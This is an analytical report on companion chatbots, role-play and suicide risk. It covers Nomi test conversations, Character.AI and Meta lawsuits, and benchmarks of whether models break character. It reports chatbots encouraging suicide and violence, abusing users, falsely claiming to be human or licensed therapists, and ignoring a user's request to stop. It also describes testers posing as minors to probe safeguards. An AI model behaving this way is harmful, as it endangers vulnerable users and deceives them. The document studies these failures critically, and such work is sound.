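OpenAI states the underlying principle as "Treat our adult users like adults", meaning it gives them as much freedom as possible without causing harm or limiting anyone else's freedom. When its plan to allow erotica for adults met a backlash, its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied, "We are not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI accepts only part of the view, since Altman also said that the mental health safeguards would stay. The plan has stalled, and the adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia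 liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in a Brazilian newspaper.

### What users say they would lose

Adults read novels about murder and suicide without anyone interrupting to ask how they are. Most people who role-play with a chatbot seem equally aware that they are engaging with fiction. Jaime Banks, who studies human-AI interaction at Syracuse University, told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that "the vast majority of users" are not delusional. An anonymous App Store reviewer compared a companion app to playing *The Sims* but found it more addictive.

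Dark material can also be the point of the story. As an example of treating adults as adults, OpenAI says its model should help a user write fiction that depicts a suicide, although by default it should not give anyone instructions for suicide.

Some users need the fiction to talk about their own lives. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts about relationships with chatbots in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*. One user approached painful experiences through invented scenarios because the distance made them easier to process. Another found it easier to describe panic in a role-play scene than to explain it to someone directly. A model that dropped its character at the first sign of real pain would interrupt both users just as the fiction began to help.

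Other users try things out with a chatbot first. One practised romantic conversations before telling a crush how he felt, and another tested different pronouns. A married university administrator in Illinois told The Banner that his AI girlfriend was a kind of "marriage practice", where he could try saying things that felt awkward. His wife agreed that the marriage was strong but was reluctant to credit the app. A company official had introduced him to the reporters, so he may not be a typical customer.

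These accounts are evidence of what people value in role-play, but weaker evidence that it does them good. Many of the Reddit accounts in favour of uninterrupted stories may also come from people whom an adults-only rule would exclude. Namvarpour and colleagues used a language model to select posts that people aged 13 to 17 had probably written, and they did not verify anyone's age.

Supporters can add that most interruptions would be mistakes, as the earlier example of a crisis classifier suggested, and that cautious models also refuse many acceptable requests. Those mistakes mostly affect adults who chose the story and know their own state of mind better than a classifier does.

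### Nomi and the user who tested it

Nomi is a companion app from a small company, Glimpse AI. *Nomi.AI*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes that the company sets a minimum age of 18 and allows sexual and violent themes. The company has written that AI can live up to its potential only if it remains "unfiltered and uncensored".

In February 2025, MIT Technology Review's *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself* described how Al Nowatzki, a podcaster from Minnesota, tested that freedom. He had been talking to a Nomi girlfriend, "Erin", for about five months. He wanted to see how far the chatbot would go and had no intention of hurting himself. He wrote a plot in which Erin died, then asked her to speak to him from the afterlife. When he said he wanted to be where she was, the chatbot encouraged him. It still agreed after he spelled out that this would mean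 killing himself. It gave him instructions and, when he pretended to hesitate, told him outright to do it. A second Nomi, left on its default settings, also encouraged suicide and later repeated the encouragement in unprompted messages.

Nowatzki reported the conversations to the company. He wanted a hard stop whenever suicide came up, or at least a helpline number. A representative answered that "we don't want to put any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts" and added that the company cared about suicide awareness. The company told the magazine that blocking words and refusing every sensitive conversation would also do serious damage, and that it preferred to teach the model to listen to users and care about them.

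The point about blocked words is sound, because a word filter would shut out a user who can describe panic only through a scene. But Nowatzki complained that a chatbot had recommended suicide, not that it had discussed it. Erin could have begged him to stay alive without leaving the afterlife or the story, so forbidding her to encourage suicide would not have broken his immersion. The reply also defends the wrong party, because the case for unbroken immersion rests on the user's freedom, and here the user asked for a limit. Whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech is a separate legal question.

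### Later tests, and a change of policy

The Conversation's *An AI companion chatbot is inciting self-harm, sexual violence and terror attacks* (2025) is a researcher's account of testing Nomi after an anonymous tip. The researcher posed as a 45-year-old man and set up a character described as a sexually submissive 16-year-old. Within 90 minutes the chatbot had described abuse, encouraged suicide when the researcher feigned suicidal thoughts, and supported an attack on other people. Glimpse AI called this a "bad-faith jailbreak attempt". It said that the app was for adults only and that several users credited it with saving their lives. It also complained that it had not received the evidence; the publication had sent it a detailed summary instead of the transcript. The company has a point that the tester built an extreme scenario, but that doesn't explain Nowatzki's second Nomi.

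The test in ABC's *'We should kill him'* (2025) is more relevant to stepping out of character. Samuel McCarthy, an Australian IT professional, gave a Nomi chatbot an interest in violence and then posed as a 15-year-old who hated his father. He told the chatbot that this was "real life" and asked what to do. By his account, it kept urging him to kill his father. McCarthy had designed a violent character, so some violence was to be expected. But respect for a user's chosen fiction can't justify the reply, because he had just said that it wasn't fiction.

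The Australian regulator, eSafety, later required Glimpse AI to answer questions about its app, Nomi. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* covers July to September 2025. During that time, Nomi did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their prompts, and on half of its models, including its own, it did not check prompts for self-harm at all. None of Glimpse AI's seven staff worked solely on safety. The company told eSafety that a well-trained language model detects distress and responds to it better than a separate detector does, which is roughly the opposite of the argument for an outside notice.

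After that period the company added a hidden, permanent instruction to every Nomi to reject encouragement of self-harm. The Banner reports that Nomis now steer talk of sexual violence and other crimes towards safer topics "without breaking character". This is close to the in-story redirect, although the company had refused to censor its model. Neither eSafety nor The Banner tested how well it works. In Australia a redirect alone may no longer be enough, because eSafety says codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbots to provide crisis information.

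### What the argument needs

The case for leaving the story alone depends on three premises:

1. The user made an informed choice.
2. The user goes on knowing that the story is fiction.
3. The story harms nobody else.

Nowatzki met all of them, which is why the conversation did him no harm. His case is a hard test because the model had no way to detect this. "I want to be where you are" is almost what Adrian's user wrote, and someone in real danger could have typed every line that Nowatzki did.

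#### Informed choice

Adults can consent to risks that nobody fully understands, as volunteers in drug trials do, but someone has to tell them that the risks are uncertain. A later article in The Conversation (2025) objects that users of AI companions are told nothing about potential risks before they start. A commentary in TNW (2026) argues that even OpenAI could not tell them much, because the long-term effects of intimacy with an AI are unknown.

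Whiteside's description of suicidal states suggests that a choice a user makes while calm can also stop suiting them later. By then, the user may have confided only in the persona. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a woman who had confided in a ChatGPT therapist persona while her human therapist did not know she was suicidal.

Minors who pass as adults have not validly chosen unbroken immersion. The researcher who tested Nomi got past its age check with a false birth date and a throwaway email address. Fortune (2025) quotes Nomi's founder, Alex Cardinell, as saying that the app is "strictly" for over-18s and that the company never marketed it to children, yet in early 2025 Google's app store rated it suitable from age 12.

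#### Knowing that it is fiction

Knowing that a character is artificial doesn't make a user safe, as the scripts for an AI therapist showed, and it doesn't remove a sense of obligation either. One user in Namvarpour and colleagues' study knew the chatbot wasn't real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, because doing so seemed to hurt the chatbot.

At least one user reported sometimes having trouble telling whether a remembered event had happened in ordinary life or in a chat. Namvarpour and colleagues see this as a sign that some chats enter people's memories alongside real events. This is a single account from a writer of unverified age, in a study that searched for signs of overreliance, so it can't show how common the confusion is. It also doesn't clearly support interrupting role-play, because the user may have known the scene was fiction while writing it and lost track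 only weeks later. In that case, saying "I'm an AI" in the middle of the scene might not have helped.

#### Harm to other people

Most role-play harms nobody outside it. GNET, a research network on extremism, points out that violent video games don't make the average player more violent and that the same may be true of chatbots. But it says a chatbot without safeguards might push people with severe mental health problems towards violence. A real teenager in the position McCarthy pretended to be in might have harmed a real father asleep upstairs.

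Other users are third parties too. If a company lets its model encourage suicide because a consenting adult might want that in a story, children who entered a false birthday will be talking to the same model. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 2% had used a companion app meant for adults. The figure for Nomi was 0.3%, which is only about six of the children surveyed but would be roughly 7,500 nationwide.

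### Consent that can change

One way supporters can repair the argument is to have users renew their consent at intervals. The app could ask once a month, for example, whether the user still wants an uninterrupted story, and mention how many hours they have spent in it. This might catch an attachment that grows slowly. It would do little for a sudden crisis, because one that began at a random point in the month would come on average 15 days before the next renewal. Asking every evening would shorten the wait, but users would get used to dismissing the question.

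Another is to keep minors out. OpenAI estimates users' ages and gives the under-18 version to anyone it is unsure about. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this version leaves out romantic language. Nomi, which has relied on users' honesty, has promised the Australian regulator further age checks. But in Namvarpour and colleagues' study, one user left a platform rather than verify their face, and another lost an app that had helped them manage their mental health. Age is also a poor guide to who is at risk. When Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors, the lawyer Meetali Jain objected in Fortune (2025) that the features which make people dependent also affect adults.

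The most promising repair is to let users set limits before the first scene. The app could ask what should happen if they write something that might be about suicide. They could choose a question from Adrian, a plain break or a panel, and pick a word that always ends the story. An interruption would then follow a decision the user made while calm, much as live-action role-players agree on signals before a game. However, the chatbot would have to obey these limits. One user in the Reddit posts told a chatbot to stop, and it replied that it would continue.

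Some users would choose never to be interrupted. A company could honour that choice for grim plots and farewell letters and still forbid the character to encourage suicide, since asking not to be interrupted is not asking for encouragement to die. The company also cannot switch off every safeguard on request. The crisis protocol in California's SB 243 applies whatever an adult has chosen, so an open statement of suicidal intent would still bring up a referral. For ambiguous lines, such as "I just want to leave it and be with you", a strict supporter of this view would let an adult decline even Adrian's question. A more moderate supporter would require that someone ask the question but let the adult choose who.

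## What the incident record shows

Each of the four views makes assumptions about what goes wrong between people and characters, and real cases are one way to check them. The main questions for each case are whether the chatbot failed to step out of character, whether the user needed disclosure, crisis help or a refusal, and how well the facts are established. The facts are usually the least certain part. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a compilation of court dockets and attorneys general's filings published by an app company, found that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury as of 25 October 2026. Most of what the lawsuits describe is therefore still allegation.

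### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14. He had spent months talking to characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*, especially one he called Dany. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a later case, draws on Garcia's account. Setzer's parents noticed him withdrawing a month or two after he started using the app, and he was newly diagnosed with anxiety and a mood disorder. He wrote in his journal that he had fallen in love with the character and that they both became depressed when they were apart.

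According to Garcia, he told Dany in their last conversation that he was coming home, and the character asked him to come as soon as possible. When he asked what would happen if he came right then, it replied, "please do, my sweet king." He died shortly afterwards.

In the story, a queen is calling her lover back. "Going home" is also one of the phrases that Whiteside wanted to trigger a hard stop in chatbots. A model that saw only this exchange could have mistaken it for a reunion scene.

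But the boy had already mentioned suicide explicitly to the same character. The New York Times reported in October 2024 that Dany responded by asking why he would do such a thing and told him, "I won't let you hurt yourself, or leave me." He answered that perhaps they could die together. The character had tried to redirect him within the story, and he replied as her lover, which is what critics of such redirects fear. Garcia also alleged a much worse exchange, in which the character asked whether he had a plan and then dismissed his doubts about it.

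If these accounts are accurate, he needed crisis help, and the chatbot should have broken character well before the last night. A model that followed the rule of breaking character when a user openly mentions suicide would have done so in the earlier exchange, where his meaning was clear.

Reminding him that Dany was not a real person would probably have helped him less. The Times reported that he already knew this, and a line above the chat stated that characters' words were made up. Garcia alleged that the app was designed to blur the distinction between characters and real people for children. Both could be true. His journal describes a character with feelings of her own, and a boy can believe that about something he knows is software.

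Character.AI said in 2024 that the user had rewritten some of the characters' replies himself, including the most sexually explicit ones. The company's statement was about the sexual messages, not his last conversation. But because the platform let users edit a character's lines, a screenshot from the app doesn't prove that the model wrote every word in it.

The only substantive ruling came on 20 May 2025, when Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would offer a remedy, so Conway did not find whether they were true. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. Conway wrote that she was not prepared to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", which left the question open. She treated the app as a product for claims about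 defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations.

Under that distinction, a missing age check or crisis panel looks like a design defect, while Dany's "please do" looks more like expression, unless a plaintiff can trace it to how the company trained the model. If other courts drew the same line, companies would have a stronger legal reason to add notices outside the role-play than to change what their characters say.

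Conway never had to apply it to evidence. Character.AI settled with Garcia in January 2026, as did Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders. They also settled with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Moen reports that the settled cases were dismissed in October 2026. No jury heard them, and no expert went through the full chat logs in open court.

### A character who tried to help

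One of the Colorado cases concerned Juliana Peralta, who died by suicide in November 2023 at age 13. Her parents sued in September 2025. The Kentucky Attorney General, retelling their account, describes her close bond with "Hero", a character from a video game. In October 2023 she told Hero that she was about to write a suicide letter. The Kentucky filing also cites a *60 Minutes* report that she had mentioned her intention 55 times and that the app never alerted her parents or sought other help.

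According to Engadget's September 2025 report on the lawsuit, Hero, the chatbot, told her not to think that way and said that the two of them had to work through it together. The reply was kind and stayed in character, but it presented Hero as the one who would help when she needed an adult who could come into her room.

This makes the case more informative about the in-story redirect than Garcia's. Hero's reply answered what she had said, so the model had apparently recognized the danger, and a gentle question from the character could have added little to her plain statement. Yu and colleagues' experts wanted outside help for this kind of statement.

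It also offers some support for a separate system. The parents describe conversations with several characters, and according to the *60 Minutes* report, between 10 and 20 of them had sexual chats with her. If each character could see only its own conversation, none of them could have known how often she had said it elsewhere, but software that read the whole account could have counted. The sexual chats are a separate failure. Those characters needed to refuse a 13-year-old, and refusing in character would have been enough if the model had kept refusing.

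She died almost a year before Character.AI announced its self-harm pop-up, so her case is no evidence of how well it works. The *60 Minutes* researchers later tried the updated app with a false age. They got a suicide help message, clicked past it and kept chatting.

### Kentucky's examples

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its two founders on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the suit as the first chatbot harm case brought by a state. Most of the chats were redacted in the public version of the complaint. On 7 October the attorney general, Russell Coleman, filed an unredacted version, which his office shared with Reuters.

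*Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes the newly visible examples, which date from 2025. One chatbot insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance and advised them to stop eating. Another encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. A user emailed the company's help centre to complain that a chatbot had turned aggressive, mocked them for having a mental illness and told them to kill themselves. Horwitz adds that the circumstances in which people produced these chats are unclear. Kentucky alleges that at least some of the users were children.

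None of the published excerpts includes a character card, so it is hard to tell whether the model failed to step out of character. The insults could have come from a bully in a school drama the user had set up, in which case the model stayed in character when the user's real distress called for stepping out. They could equally have come from a character who was supposed to be a friend.

The emailed complaint suggests the second kind of failure. A chatbot that had "become aggressive" presumably wasn't aggressive before, and its reported message, which began "Bro I don't care", doesn't sound much like a character speaking. If it wasn't playing a role, the reply was simply abusive, and it would also have scored badly for persona fidelity, since a character written as kind should have stayed kind. A reward for staying in character would have discouraged it.

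The January version of the complaint has a clearer example of a chatbot staying in character. It cites a reporter who talked to a character built to promote anorexia, from an account with a declared age of 16. The character urged extreme dieting and exercise. A warning appeared only after the harmful advice and did not end the conversation. The problem appears to be that the model played the part as written. Breaking character halfway through would have been an odd remedy, because the user needed the platform not to host the character at all.

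The model most clearly needed to offer crisis help to the user who was considering self-harm, whatever character it was playing. In the other cases, it mainly needed to avoid writing something, which it could have done in or out of character.

*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes how a technology journalist tried to reproduce the alleged replies after the unredacted filing and could not. The company had added safeguards by then, which may explain the failure. A short test can also easily miss rare replies. If a chatbot produced such a reply in one conversation in 500, a tester who tried 20 times would have a 96% chance of never seeing it.

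Coleman also alleges that the company designed its characters in a way that "prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". This is the closest the lawsuit comes to the argument about training rewards. He cites an interview in which the co-founder Noam Shazeer talked of launching as fast as possible, and alleges that the company used people's chats to fine-tune its model. This is evidence of haste and a commercial motive, but it doesn't show which replies the company rewarded or whether the model became less likely to step out of character as a result.

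### Big sis Billie

The best-documented case of a chatbot failing to disclose that it was an AI involves Meta. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man whose mind had weakened after a stroke, had been chatting on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a character Meta first developed with Kendall Jenner. The character flirted with him, assured him that she was real and invited him to an address in New York. He fell on his way to meet her and died of his injuries in March 2025.

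Wongbandue did not know he was talking to a chatbot, or was not sure enough of it to stay at home. A truthful answer might have corrected that, but the character claimed to be a real person, which Gausen and colleagues' rule would have forbidden however romantic the scene. An in-story redirect would have been a poor substitute for the truth, because if Billie had told him she was busy that evening, he might have waited a day and gone then.

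Meta did provide notices outside the character's voice. It put a warning at the top of the chat that AI had generated the messages, and a small "AI" label with the character's name. Reuters found that Billie's first few messages pushed the warning off the screen. The small label was then the only notice in view while the character insisted to a cognitively impaired man that she was real. Washington's new law tries to prevent this conflict between notice and character, at least for some users.

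His family gave Reuters the whole conversation, which was only about a thousand words long. The false claim is therefore much better established than any reply in the Kentucky filing, because we can read what came before and after it. The link to his death is less direct, since he died from a fall and his poor health made both the journey and the confusion more dangerous. Still, he is unlikely to have been travelling to that address if the character had not given it to him.

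Reuters also obtained Meta's internal standards for its chatbots and found no restriction on the chatbots telling users they were real people. If that is right, the chatbot broke no company rule when it falsely told him it was real. Meta declined to comment on his death and said that the character did not purport to be Jenner, which does not address the chatbot's claim to be a real person.

### Characters with a professional title

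A character who claims to be a doctor deceives the user about something narrower. Garcia alleged that one of her son's chatbots claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. Kentucky complains of characters titled "psychologist", "therapist" and "doctor". The public radio station WKMS (2026) reports that the state accuses them of "providing minors with mental health advice without any professional degree."

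There is little doubt that characters made false claims. Hengesbach and Winters recorded one in their test, and anyone could find characters with professional titles by searching the platform. Character.AI also knew about them. The Kentucky Attorney General notes that in December 2024 the company added stronger disclaimers to such characters but left them in place. The filing also cites a page in the company's help centre for users who thought a real person had started typing and wanted to know whether anyone was watching their chats.

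States can act on this without linking a character to a death. Kentucky's consumer law bans misleading practices, so the attorney general argues that the company's statements and omissions were likely to mislead reasonable consumers. He is asking for court orders and up to $2,000 per wilful violation. In August 2025, the Texas attorney general accused Meta and Character.AI of misleading children with mental health claims. *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers* (Nguyen, 2026) announces a filing by several states in Character.AI's bankruptcy. Oregon's concerns in that announcement also include characters who present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors.

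These cases may therefore be the easiest for a state to win. They also require the least change to a character, since the company could stop a therapist character from claiming a licence without altering the rest of the role. Correcting a user who already believes the character is licensed would require a larger change.

### What reaches a courtroom

People sue when something has gone badly wrong, so the lawsuits leave out cases where a character broke off, asked about suicide and persuaded someone to call a friend. They can document a failure or an allegation of one, but not how often characters fail or whether one way of stepping out of character works better than another.

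Some deaths among users would have occurred even without a chatbot. Kentucky says Character.AI has more than 20 million monthly users. The World Health Organization estimates about nine suicides a year for every 100,000 people, which would mean about 1,800 a year in a group of 20 million. Character.AI's users are younger than the world population, so the real number is probably lower, but it would not be close to zero. A death soon after a chat is therefore weak evidence by itself that the chatbot contributed. Transcripts can make the evidence much stronger because they show what the character said and what the person had told it beforehand.

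Most of those transcripts are partial. Plaintiffs choose excerpts that support their case, and companies choose what to disclose in reply. Readers rarely get the character card, the part of the chat still in the model's memory, or a record of whether a classifier flagged the chat. Without these it is hard to tell whether a model failed to detect the danger, detected it but stayed in character, or followed an instruction in the card. Each of these problems would need a different fix. Nowatzki's conversations with his Nomi girlfriend are better documented than most of the lawsuits, but he was testing the app and was never in danger.

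The people in these cases had other problems, including a new psychiatric diagnosis in one and the effects of a stroke in another. A chatbot can contribute to a death without being its only cause, and crisis responses are meant for vulnerable users. But the more causes there are, the harder it is to say that clearly breaking character would have changed the outcome. If the chatbot playing Dany had done so, Sewell Setzer might have called someone, or he might have opened a chat with another character.

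Several of the best-known lawsuits don't involve role-play characters. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old boy allege that ChatGPT, a general assistant, contributed to his suicide. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) covers suits by eight attorneys general who want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. These cases bear little on how a chatbot should step out of character, because ChatGPT was speaking as itself. Even Kentucky's complaint includes some evidence of this kind. It quotes a warning that teenagers may trust a chatbot about mental health because it did well on their homework, which sounds more like an assistant than a role-play character.

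If the allegations are true, a chatbot can mishandle a suicidal user over a long conversation without a character card, a romance or any reward for immersion. Some failures on companion apps may then have causes other than role-play, which teaching characters to step out would not remove.

### The company's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or looks for a buyer. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would wind the platform down if it received no suitable bid. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* mentions debts of more than $50 million and high development costs. The company had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's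 *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The lawsuits and the ban on open-ended chat for minors may have contributed, but because the losses had several sources, the bankruptcy is poor evidence that companies can't afford to make characters safer.

Oregon and other states filed their notice two days later, asking for protections for children and consumers in any sale. They were mainly worried about the chats, in which people had described their mental health, among other things. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions by early November, none of which appeared in the company's standard sale contract. The News International reports that 42 attorneys general had objected by December. They want the buyer to keep the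 privacy promises that Character.AI made to its users.

Character.AI announced the winning bids on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, for the app, the brand and the AI models. It plans to keep the platform running, and adult users would keep their characters and chat histories. Disney, which demanded in 2025 that Character.AI remove Disney characters, would pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and would not receive users' chats. Neither sale is final. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both sales around the end of the month.

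The sale may make it harder to hold anyone responsible for the older cases. In *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asks to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. Bankruptcy does not normally stop a state from enforcing its consumer laws, so Kentucky can probably continue. But if it won a penalty, it might have to collect from whatever remained of the old company, alongside the other creditors.

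The fate of the chats is also unresolved. Under the terms of the sale, the buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or their data. Both the states and the children who wrote these conversations have good reason to want them kept off the market. But the same logs could show how often a child told a character about suicide and how the character responded, including the times it responded well and nobody sued. If the old company deletes the logs without letting independent researchers count these cases under strict privacy rules, nobody will be able to compare the good responses with the bad ones.

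## Whether models notice a real person in trouble inside a story

Court records rarely show whether a model missed the signs that a user was in danger or noticed them and stayed in character anyway. Researchers can study this more closely by instructing a second language model to play a suicidal user. They then know that the simulated user is suicidal, and they can test dozens of chatbots with the same user. But they still see only the replies, and a reply that ignores the danger doesn't show whether the chatbot noticed it.

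### Obvious crises and disguised ones

In August 2026, Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, published a test of this kind. Its 157 simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. They held more than 50,000 conversations, of about 20 messages each, with 77 versions of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges then scored the chatbots on 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half have a well understood effect on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory.

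Recent models did well when the crisis was obvious. Transluce found almost no cases of them endorsing or facilitating suicide, and they directed users to human support much more often than older models did. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce could test the older models only through developer APIs, so those models may have behaved better in the apps most people used.

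The models did worse when the user asked for a piece of writing. They would still help with a story even when its details suggested it was about the user's own suicide, and a few helped with farewell notes to loved ones. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, says in Axios' *Study* that models aren't good at detecting this. But the same article reports that models increasingly combine help and harm in a single reply, urging the user to seek support and then supplying the writing, so a model that does this has detected some sign of trouble. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, describes a similar pattern in other research, where chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to resources.

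Helping with such a story isn't always wrong, because some people find it easier to describe their own pain through fiction. Transluce calls it a grey area. Counting how often models agree to write therefore doesn't show how often they make a mistake. Counting how often they also ask about the writer would be more useful.

Models have more trouble recognizing hints of risk than open statements. In a test by the company Mpathic, trained psychologists held long conversations with chatbots, using scenarios in which clinicians had included both explicit and subtle signs of risk. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models had trouble with the subtle signs. "I just want to leave it and be with you" is a subtle sign at best, and it is also an ordinary line of romantic dialogue.

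Transluce also compared the developer interface with the apps that consumers use. Apart from banners that point to resources, the apps were not generally safer, so most of their extra protection came from a notice outside the chatbot's replies. But these apps were general assistants, and a banner in ChatGPT doesn't have to compete with a fictional character for the user's attention.

### Distress in the middle of a role-play

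Telos' blog post *The Oldest Failure Mode in Chatbot Safety Still Isn't Fixed* describes a more direct test. In May 2026, Telos put twelve models through a harmful role-play in which the user began to show real distress while still speaking within the fiction. Each model played the scene ten times, with five turns per run. Four models reliably broke character, five stayed in the role-play despite the warning signs, and three varied from run to run. Claude Haiku, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 had perfect scores in all ten runs.

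This is the situation that matters for companions, but the test had only one scenario. Even with ten passes out of ten, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. The role-play was also harmful from the start, so a model could have stopped it because of its content without noticing anything about the user.

A model that breaks character at every opportunity would also get a perfect score. This may partly explain Claude Haiku's result, since Claude Haiku 4.5 also tended to break character in Ghate and colleagues' villain test. When the researchers rewrote scenes that had led to a clear break, keeping the same kind of pressure from the player, Haiku clearly broke character again in 86% of the new versions.

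The two open models in that test made the opposite mistake and overrode the player's safety signals. Missed hints probably explain little of this, because the safety rule covers explicit signals, such as the agreed safeword, which the models could recognize with little insight into the player's state of mind.

The wording of the prompt may explain more. Besides the rule about safety signals, it tells the model that the villain never breaks character, and it ends: "Stay in character at all times. You are the antagonist. Act like it." A model that gives more weight to instructions that are repeated or come late would favor staying in character. Many character cards probably have the same imbalance, because their creators write at length about the character and briefly, if at all, about when to stop. If so, even with a better detector, the model would still need permission to act on what it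 detects.

Each model in this test had 240 conversations of eight turns. GPT-5-mini played the player and judged the replies. It agreed with the human annotators on 76.1% of ratings, about as often as they agreed with each other, and agreement rose to 90.7% for clear breaches. The exact percentages could therefore be somewhat off, but errors of that size are unlikely to explain why the models failed in opposite directions. The test is less informative about fear or despair, because Ghate and colleagues varied what players asked for and how they pursued it, but acknowledge that their map of behaviour has no dimension for emotion.

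A fairer test of whether models notice real danger would run each scene twice, once with a user in real danger and once with a user who is only telling a story, and end both versions with the same line. The score would be the share of dangerous scenes in which the model broke character, minus the share of harmless scenes in which it did. A model that always or never broke character would score zero.

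### Seven turns with a companion

Companion apps seem to handle crises worse than general assistants. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* reports a study in which Brewster and colleagues posed as teenagers with serious problems, including suicidal thoughts. The companions did worse on all five measures, among them empathy and recognising when a human professional should take over. Even the general assistants failed to mention a resource such as a helpline in about a quarter of conversations. But the two groups differed in their underlying models, prompts and training, so the comparison can't show that playing a character caused the gap.

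*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed some of these differences by giving ten models the same roles to play. It uses 1,300 settings, 100 for each of 13 kinds of harm. Each setting combines an invented user, a character suited to that user, and a situation that tests for one harmful behaviour. The model playing the companion received only the character card and the chat. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, with instructions to press for the harmful behaviour, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the companion had shown it.

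The researchers ran every setting at four conversation lengths. On average, 9.80% of conversations were unsafe at one turn, 19.71% at three, 25.08% at five and 28.14% at seven.

| Model | Unsafe at one turn | Unsafe at seven turns | Average of the four lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.24% | 5.39% | 3.80% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.49% | 8.12% | 6.70% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 2.72% | 9.86% | 6.99% |
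| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.73% | 9.62% | 7.97% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.63% | 18.45% | 11.54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9.00% | 32.21% | 22.20% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.02% | 38.98% | 27.33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.93% | 49.84% | 36.48% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 23.18% | 51.06% | 40.63% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.02% | 57.91% | 43.18% |

These rates are for conversations under pressure, since Liao and colleagues chose Gemini to play the user because it provoked more failures than the other models they tried. The comparison between companions is still useful, and the gap is wide enough that the choice of model could matter more than anything in the character card. Short tests can also mislead developers. After one turn, MiniMax-M3 looks as safe as MiMo V2.6 Pro, but after seven it fails nearly twice as often.

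A conversation counts as unsafe if any reply in it is unsafe, so a longer one has more chances to fail. The rising totals therefore don't establish that long conversations make a model less cautious. If every reply had an independent 9.80% chance of being unsafe, 51% of seven-turn conversations would be unsafe, far more than the 28.14% the researchers found. About 4.6% of the seven-turn conversations became unsafe at the first reply, and about 4.5% first became unsafe at the sixth or seventh. So the risk of a first failure per reply was lower at the end than at the start, perhaps because conversations with weaker models or in harder settings had already failed.

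Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that chatbots become less safe during a conversation, because they scored every turn separately in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*. They simulated 810 conversations, typically eight turns long, between nine general chatbots and users with 30 psychiatric profiles. Concerning behaviour tended to increase over the conversation, and fastest with users who had mania or psychosis. The chatbots included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer recent. The newer chatbots tested were mostly safer. A later version in *Nature Medicine*, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), adds a validation study with clinicians.

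The chatbots behaved worst when users wanted an extreme state affirmed as meaningful, or wanted emotional closeness. Both are common in romantic role-play. In one of Weilnhammer and colleagues' examples, an insecure user asks whether the chatbot really cares about them. It answers warmly, and the user comes to rely on it more and asks again. Each reply looks kind, so a judge reading them one at a time might find nothing wrong. Adrian's character card practically requires such warm replies.

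### What counts as safe

Liao and colleagues label a conversation safe if the companion declines, redirects, or otherwise avoids the harmful behaviour. An in-story redirect and a plain refusal therefore count equally, so the results can't show which works better. A companion can also be labelled safe without noticing any risk. If the setting tests whether Adrian encourages self-harm, he could presumably pass by changing the subject to the weather. He would fail the clinicians' rubric that Belli and colleagues use, because it scores chatbots on whether they recognised the risk and asked about it.

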